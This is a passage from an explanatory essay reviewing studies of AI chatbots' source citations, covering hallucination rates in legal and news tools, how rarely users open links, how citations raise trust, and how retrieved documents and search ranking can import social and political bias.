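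A chatbot that searches for sources can still give wrong answers. The page it finds may be wrong, which is probably why DeepMind's GopherCite did almost no better than the same model without citations on questions about common misconceptions. The page may be out of date, like the old article that GPT-5.6 Luna cited for the name of PayPal's chief executive. Or the model may retrieve the right page and still answer from what it learned in training.

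### Legal research and news

Legal research tools that use retrieval still hallucinate, although law should be a good field for retrieval because courts publish their decisions and legal databases contain few blogs or advertisements. LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said that retrieval let its tools avoid hallucinations. Magesh and Surani (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, the first preregistered study of such tools, which means they committed to a plan before collecting the results. They found that Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's two tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

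GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the legal tools. That is consistent with retrieval helping, but the study didn't compare one model with and without retrieval, and outsiders couldn't see how the tools worked. The tools have probably improved since 2024. The study's more lasting point may be that good sources don't guarantee accurate answers, because a program can retrieve a genuine case and misstate what the court decided, or apply a decision that a higher court later overturned.

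News is harder because the facts change from day to day. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, extended an earlier BBC study. Journalists in 18 countries, employed by 22 different media organizations, judged answers to questions about current affairs in 14 languages. The answers came from four assistants: Gemini, Perplexity, ChatGPT and Copilot.

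beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* repeats the headline finding that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Library Learning Space adds that attributions were missing, misleading or incorrect in 31% of answers, and that 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant answered about the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%.

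An answer that states the news correctly but credits it to the wrong broadcaster can still count toward the 45%, so that figure is not a rate of false answers. The 20% is more relevant to someone who only wants to know what happened, and it's high enough to be worrying. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since AI assistants compete with them for audiences. In the full report, EBU and BBC argue that publishers need more control over how assistants use their content. That interest doesn't make the journalists' judgments wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the work.

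The study did not test chatbots without search, which could hardly have answered questions about that week's news. It therefore measures how many errors remain with search, but not whether search added or removed any. The results were somewhat better than in the BBC's first round, published in February 2025. In October 2025, EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

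### How often people open the links

If between a fifth and a third of the answers in some fields have serious faults, it matters whether readers check them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of everyday behavior. Researchers from the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults, with their consent, in March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the search results. Participants clicked on a source in the summary in only about 1% of their visits to those pages.

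They also clicked on the ordinary results less often, in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for the length and form of the question and each person's habits. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the summaries caused the differences.

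The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted clicks on only the first three sources and collected the summaries a few weeks after the searches. The figure also covers many questions that nobody would bother to check, such as how long to boil an egg. But even if the true figure were several times higher, the great majority of readers would still rely on the summary.

People check more in experiments, where somebody is watching and the task may be to judge the answer, but still not very much:

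- Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each. Those who got answers with citations checked them for 9.77% of the answers. "Checking" here only meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address.
- Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, paid 308 people to answer difficult questions with a chatbot's help. For half of the questions the chatbot provided three links, and 189 people never clicked on any of them. Another 45 clicked every time links were available.
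- Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, told 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on about 12% of references in ChatGPT and fewer in the others. With 12 participants, all from one university's undergraduates, this is only suggestive.

People describe themselves as much more careful in surveys. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the browsing data. Someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say "some of the time", and respondents often checked answers by searching the web, which wouldn't count as a click on a citation. Some people probably also gave the answer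 that made them look responsible.

One reason readers don't check sources is the amount of work. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), researchers put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots and search tools. The tools cited an average of 7.3 to 14.7 sources per answer, with ChatGPT citing the most. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened links spent about a minute longer on a question, and they had only three links to choose from. At a minute per source, checking an average ChatGPT answer would take about 15 minutes, far longer than reading it.

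### Citations that raise trust without a click

Citations can make an answer look more reliable even when nobody opens the links. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, some citations were relevant to the answer and others were taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

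Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that readers distinguished even less between good and bad references. They showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI on nine topics, including vaccines and gun control. People trusted answers with reference links more and were more willing to share them with a friend. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. Ding and colleagues' participants may have done slightly better because a web address about an entirely different subject is easier to spot than a plausible link that doesn't work.

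The votes in *Search Arena* show much the same preference outside the laboratory. *Search Arena* checked the citations in about 800 conversations and estimated how strongly each kind was associated with winning a vote. The coefficients were nearly the same for supporting citations (0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may also have been better in other respects. But the results fit the earlier suggestion that training on people's preferences may encourage bad citations.

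Warren and colleagues' own experiment, with 5,151 participants, is a partial exception. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Small icons for the sources had little effect on how accurate people thought the answer was, and any effect on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Participants could not click the icons, which may also have been easy to overlook.

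The same experiment shows why readers need something to check. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and incorrect answers at 3.63. One incorrect answer gave a starting dose of the drug that was five times too high. Participants were generally more skeptical of medical answers, but most people can't recognize a wrong dose by reading it.

### What happens when people do check

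Kim and colleagues' experiment also tested whether links help people reject false answers. The questions were hard and had two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). The chatbot was wrong half the time. People accepted 78.2% of its wrong answers without links and 68.2% with them. Links also made people somewhat more likely to accept its correct answers.

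That ten-point improvement applies only to single-sentence answers. Real chatbots nearly always explain their answers, and the explanations made people more likely to accept wrong ones. When the chatbot gave an explanation, people accepted 82.8% of wrong answers without links and 76.9% with them, so the more realistic benefit is about six points. People were also more confident in their final answers when there were links, even when the chatbot was wrong.

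When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who had none. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the links. Those who opened a source still ended up with the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the researchers had found the sources to be real, relevant and generally accurate. The relevant sentence is evidently hard to find on a long web page.

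Showing readers the relevant passage makes checking easier. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people judge statements that an AI had extracted from three science articles. Of these statements, 30% were false. One group had the full article, one had the three paragraphs most relevant to the statement, and one had a second AI's explanation of why the statement was right or wrong. The researchers excluded results from people who hadn't looked at this material, so the experiment measures what checking achieves when people do it.

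Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, but the average hides how well each group caught errors. That can be worked out from the other figures. If *e* is the share of false statements that people accepted, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = 0.3*e* − 0.3(1 − *e*), so *e* = (acceptance rate − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

because both rates include the true statements that people accepted, and differ only in how they count the false ones.

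| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Statements accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| False statements accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

People with the paragraphs caught about four in five false statements and worked faster than those with the full article, but they also rejected about 16% of the true statements. People with the AI's explanation were fastest but missed most of the false statements. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI explanations, because the researchers' prompt asked the second AI to justify each statement. Still, it is not unusual for an AI to defend its own mistakes.

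The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as where a study took place, but the full article gave the best results for summaries and lists. A quoted paragraph may therefore be enough to check a date but not whether a chatbot has summarized a report fairly.

### Whether a few checkers can protect everyone else

Supporters of citations can reply that most readers never need to click. Few people who read Wikipedia look up its sources, but those who do can correct the article for everyone. If each reader has a 1% chance of opening a source, the chance that at least one of *n* readers opens it is

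1 − 0.99^*n*

For an article with 500 readers, that is more than 99%.

This is hard to apply to chatbots because a chatbot usually writes a new answer for each person, so *n* is often 1. A user who finds a mistake can't correct the answer that the next user will get. The few users who check can protect the rest only if the developer learns of the mistakes they find and acts on them.

There is some evidence that users' error reports help make chatbots more accurate. OpenAI keeps a set of conversations that users marked as containing factual errors, and tests new models on it. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on these conversations than GPT-5.5 Instant. But it improved by about the same amount on two other sets of questions, so the users' reports may not have been the reason. OpenAI also doesn't say how many of these users found the error by opening a link, and some probably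 already knew the subject.

Outside auditors also check chatbots' answers, and citations make their work much easier. The broadcasters' study is one such audit. The improvement since the BBC's first round is consistent with companies responding to criticism, but the models were improving anyway.

Checking is part of an editor's or reviewer's job, but in a small survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of 30 reviewers of academic papers did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Among authors, 41.5% copied references into their papers without checking them. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, an interview study from October 2026, reports that checking citations gets little attention in peer review, even though the participants increasingly had reasons to distrust them. If reviewers mostly assume that someone else has checked, a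 false reference can get past several people.

Software could check citations without the lapses that occur when people get tired or assume that someone else has checked. Earlier tests showed that a short program can remove nearly all dead links from a chatbot's answer before anyone reads it. Checking whether a page supports a claim is harder. The model that judged citations for the CITETRACE study agreed with most human readers about 90% of the time. At that rate, it would misjudge one or two of the 15 or so citations in an average ChatGPT answer. That would be accurate enough to send a doubtful sentence back for another search, but not to certify an answer as correct. Irons and colleagues' results also suggest hiding the software's verdict from readers, because people who see one tend to stop looking for errors.

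The reviewers in the interview study proposed that AI check the less important citations and people check the ones that a paper's argument depends on. A chatbot could do something similar by running automatic checks on every citation and showing the source's exact words beside the claims that would do most harm if they were wrong, such as the dose of a drug. Several of the eight chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted such excerpts because they take less effort to check than a link, and the browsing data give little reason to expect people to make more effort.

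## Whether citing sources reduces bias or imports it

Web search helps a chatbot give a minor politician's birthplace correctly because some page probably has it right. Stereotypes are harder to correct this way, because the pages a chatbot finds come from much the same web as the text it learned them from.

### Evidence in place of stereotypes

Some people hope that retrieval will reduce bias by using documents to displace the associations a model learned in training. Ranjan, Grover and Polyzou (2026), in *LLMs Must Use Functor-Based and RAG-Driven Bias Mitigation for Fairness*, give the example of a user who asks about nursing, a job that models tend to associate with women. The system retrieves documents about men who lead in nursing, and the model bases its answer on them. Developers can inspect and replace such documents without retraining the model. Citations may also show readers whose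 view they are getting, such as a landlords' association's view of rent control.

In a position paper that draws its evidence from earlier studies, Ranjan and colleagues propose combining retrieval with a mathematical method that would map words such as "man" and "woman" to a neutral "person" inside the model. They concede that retrieval helps only if somebody chooses the sources carefully and the search system ranks them for accuracy instead of engagement. This is a major concession because a collection chosen to emphasize male nurses could create its own false impression.

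### What retrieved documents do to bias scores

The best experimental support comes from Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*. They measured how strongly Llama 3 8B, a small open model, preferred stereotyped words to their opposites, first without documents and then with five retrieved passages. With the passages, the preference weakened for nine of ten kinds of bias, including gender, race and religion, but grew for social class. The overall score fell from 2.72 to 2.33 with passages from Wikipedia and to 2.31 with passages from C4, the filtered web collection.

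Wikipedia and C4, a web crawl, worked equally well, which somewhat weakens the argument that citing sources reduces bias. Perhaps almost any extra text weakens a stereotype by giving the model something else to draw on. The benefit also disappeared when Parihar and Cheng told the model to reason step by step, which raised the bias score to 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with C4, well above its starting value.

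Documents that are themselves about social groups have a much stronger effect. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, collected 64,142 sentences, pairing stereotypes, such as one about women being unable to drive, with their reverse, in this case about men. Sixteen models then answered questions with ten of these sentences in front of them. In one question, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The only correct answer is that nobody can tell. The score is

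bias = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all questions

The table gives the results on gender for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Both kinds | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Qwen 72B Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
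| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Without documents, GPT-3.5 gave 52 more stereotyped answers than answers of the opposite kind per 1,000 questions. With stereotyped documents, it gave 145 more. Stereotyped sentences raised the bias score in all sixteen models. Sentences that reversed the stereotypes lowered it in thirteen, and in Mistral they strengthened a bias in the opposite direction. The documents had much less effect when the question contained enough information to answer it. Few real searches return ten sentences like these, so although the experiment shows how much bad documents can affect a model's answers, it provides little evidence of how often a search would retrieve them.

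Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) report in *No Free Lunch* that even harmless documents can make a model less fair. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models with document collections in which between 0% and 100% of the examples were unfair. A collection with 20% unfair examples was enough to produce biased answers. Even with no unfair examples, fairness fell in all four models when they predicted students' reading scores, and in the two GPT models when they answered questions about age, gender and social class. Hu and colleagues think documents make a model more confident, so it answers "I do not know" less often. On a question like the one about the secretary, any other answer is a guess, and the guess tends to follow the stereotype.

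A possible weakness in this result is that the harmless documents in the question-answering test were questions paired with definite answers, which may have shown the model by example that it should always choose an answer. An ordinary encyclopedia article might not do that. The explanation is still plausible, since people add search to a chatbot largely so that it will say "I don't know" less often.

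These three studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Parihar and Cheng retrieved general prose, while the other two studies used material written to test for bias. The effect of retrieval seems to depend mostly on which text is retrieved, and neither users nor outside researchers choose that text in a commercial chatbot.

### How a search system settles whose pages count

A chatbot can cite only the pages available to it. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, *Nature* and the *New York Times*, that Gemini never cited in thousands of answers. All 21 had used a setting that tells Google not to let Gemini use their pages. Publishers have good reasons to refuse, since they earn nothing from readers who never visit their sites. But *Synthetic Sources?* cites research in which reputable news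 sites blocked AI crawlers more often than sites containing misinformation did. In its own audit of pages cited by four AI search tools, a program that detects machine-written text classed about 16% as AI-generated. A chatbot could therefore cite, as evidence, a web page that repeats a stereotype written by another model.

The model usually writes the search query, and it can put its own preferences there. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked three AI search engines for recommendations in the Italian market, in areas such as travel and insurance. In travel, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned were already in its first query, before it had seen a single page, compared with 7% of the least popular. Across the three engines, a brand that people searched for ten times as often on Google appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web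 search and 0.89 more with it. Search did nothing to reduce the preference for famous names. (Famous brands may sometimes be better, so not all of this preference is unjustified.)

Next, the search system ranks what it finds, and the model reads only the top few pages. A small change to the query can change which pages those are. In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2025 study of small language models, changing a demographic detail caused a fairness failure at the retrieval stage in 28.5% of cases. Two users could therefore get different evidence before the model starts writing. Better ranking may not fix this, because *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) reports that even near-perfect ranking by relevance did not make results significantly fairer to different groups.

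The language of a question can also affect how many sources a chatbot cites, but the effect varies by chatbot. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) compared Chinese and English versions of the same prompts. Google's AI cited an average of 11.6 pages for the English versions and 7.5 for the Chinese ones, while ChatGPT cited slightly more for the Chinese. Asking in another language doesn't guarantee local sources. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) describes a study of Microsoft Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, which found that the chatbot relied heavily on English-language sources from Britain and the United States whatever language the researchers used.

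### AI search compared with ordinary search

Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. Each returned about nine links per query, but the AI Overviews and ordinary results shared only around three. This difference doesn't necessarily indicate bias. On a measure that gives more weight to top-ranked links, Google's ordinary results had even less in common with Bing's than with the AI Overviews.

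Both AI systems were also less likely than ordinary search to use government and educational sites, and more likely to use sites that Google owns, such as YouTube. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found a similar pattern in medicine. AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often than the ordinary results did, and academic health systems and government health services less often. This is consistent with CITETRACE, where more than a quarter of citations came from an unsuitable kind of source.

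These patterns can change quickly. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that government health, research and regulators' sites have risen in ChatGPT's US citations. Most free answers to users who had not logged in involved no search, so sources could neither correct nor worsen them. Audits that use an API may also miss what ordinary users see. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that the API matched ChatGPT's choice of sites better than its choice of exact pages. Findings about types of site are therefore probably more reliable than findings about particular articles.

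### Political skew in news sources

Yang examined 366,087 citations that twelve models gave to real users in spring 2025, and 9% of them led to news outlets. Yang estimated an outlet's political leaning from the party registration of the Twitter users who shared its articles.

| Company | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | Share of the top 20 outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 67.3% |
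| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 28.5% |

Most of the remaining citations went to outlets that this method places in the center. These outlets include CNN and the *New York Times*, so many American conservatives would think the skew is larger than the table suggests. Reuters alone received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations.

Whether this is bias depends on the comparison. Models lean left even without search, but ordinary search engines also return more left-leaning news. One study that Yang reviews found an AI search tool slightly less left-leaning than Google News. Much of the skew may therefore come from the search results the AI tools use. Some of it might also reflect quality, since 90% to 96% of the news citations went to outlets rated highly for reliability, though that would not justify leaving out reliable conservative outlets.

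The evidence here offers little support for the second hope, that readers will notice whose view they are getting. In 1,534 comparisons between answers that both cited news, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets had a detectable effect on which answer users preferred.

### Russian state media and Grokipedia

In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, published *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of four chatbots. It reports that 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The figure rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for slanted ones and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian claim. ChatGPT cited one article from the broadcaster RT through an Azerbaijani website that had reposted it, so the web address would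 not have shown readers that the article came from Russian state media.

Other tests found much less. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated claims from a network of pro-Kremlin sites called Pravda in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticizes that test for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that debunked the claims. In its own test of 416 answers, 8% cited Pravda sites and only 1% used them to support a false claim. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, in response to narrow questions that few reputable outlets had covered, a gap researchers call a data void. If that explanation is right, part of the remedy is more reporting on neglected subjects, which AI companies can't provide by retraining a model.

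*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier audits suggested, and that they question the Kremlin's account more than half the time when they give it. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard that also covered Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Individual failures still occur, such as the one reported in July in Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).

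Chatbots have also started to cite Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk had his company's chatbot write because he disliked Wikipedia. When Grossman and colleagues asked what members of Congress and their defeated opponents were known for, Gemini relied more on Grokipedia and less on official sites such as congress.gov than ordinary search did. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, gives Grokipedia some credit for finding obscure details. But it had stopped taking updates in April 2026, as Techdirt reported that August, and was missing even SpaceX's stock market listing in June. A chatbot could have cited Grokipedia's page on SpaceX, reported it accurately, and still misled the reader.

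### Judgments that no source can vouch for

Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot to score Maria's application for a project manager job. The chatbot gives her 6 out of 10, explains that the job usually requires experience with budgets, which she lacks, and cites a trade association's survey. The survey is a suitable source, it supports the statement, and the chatbot really used it. But if the same résumé had arrived under the name Mark, the chatbot might have given it a 7 and cited the same survey. Whether the 6 is fair depends on how the chatbot scores the same résumé under different names, which the survey can't show, so the recruiter would learn more by changing the name and asking again.

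The citation still has some use, because Maria can now argue that this particular job involves no budget, but it can't help with tone. A chatbot could scold a man more harshly than a woman for spending the money set aside for the bees' winter feed, and still link both to the same sensible page about trust between partners.

Monaco and colleagues gave four models a shopping question and five product pages to rank, and changed only the names on one page. That page ranked 3.21 on average with its real brand and product names and 3.65 with invented ones, where 1 is best. A shopper may reasonably prefer a company with a reputation, but a new company would face the same disadvantage however good its product was, and a link to its page would not show this.

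Code that chatbots write has a similar problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) compared code that models wrote with and without web search for tasks such as credit decisions. Search reduced bias for some personal characteristics and occasionally intensified it, but overall levels stayed about the same. A line of code that lowers an applicant's credit score because of their age contains no factual claim that a better source could correct.
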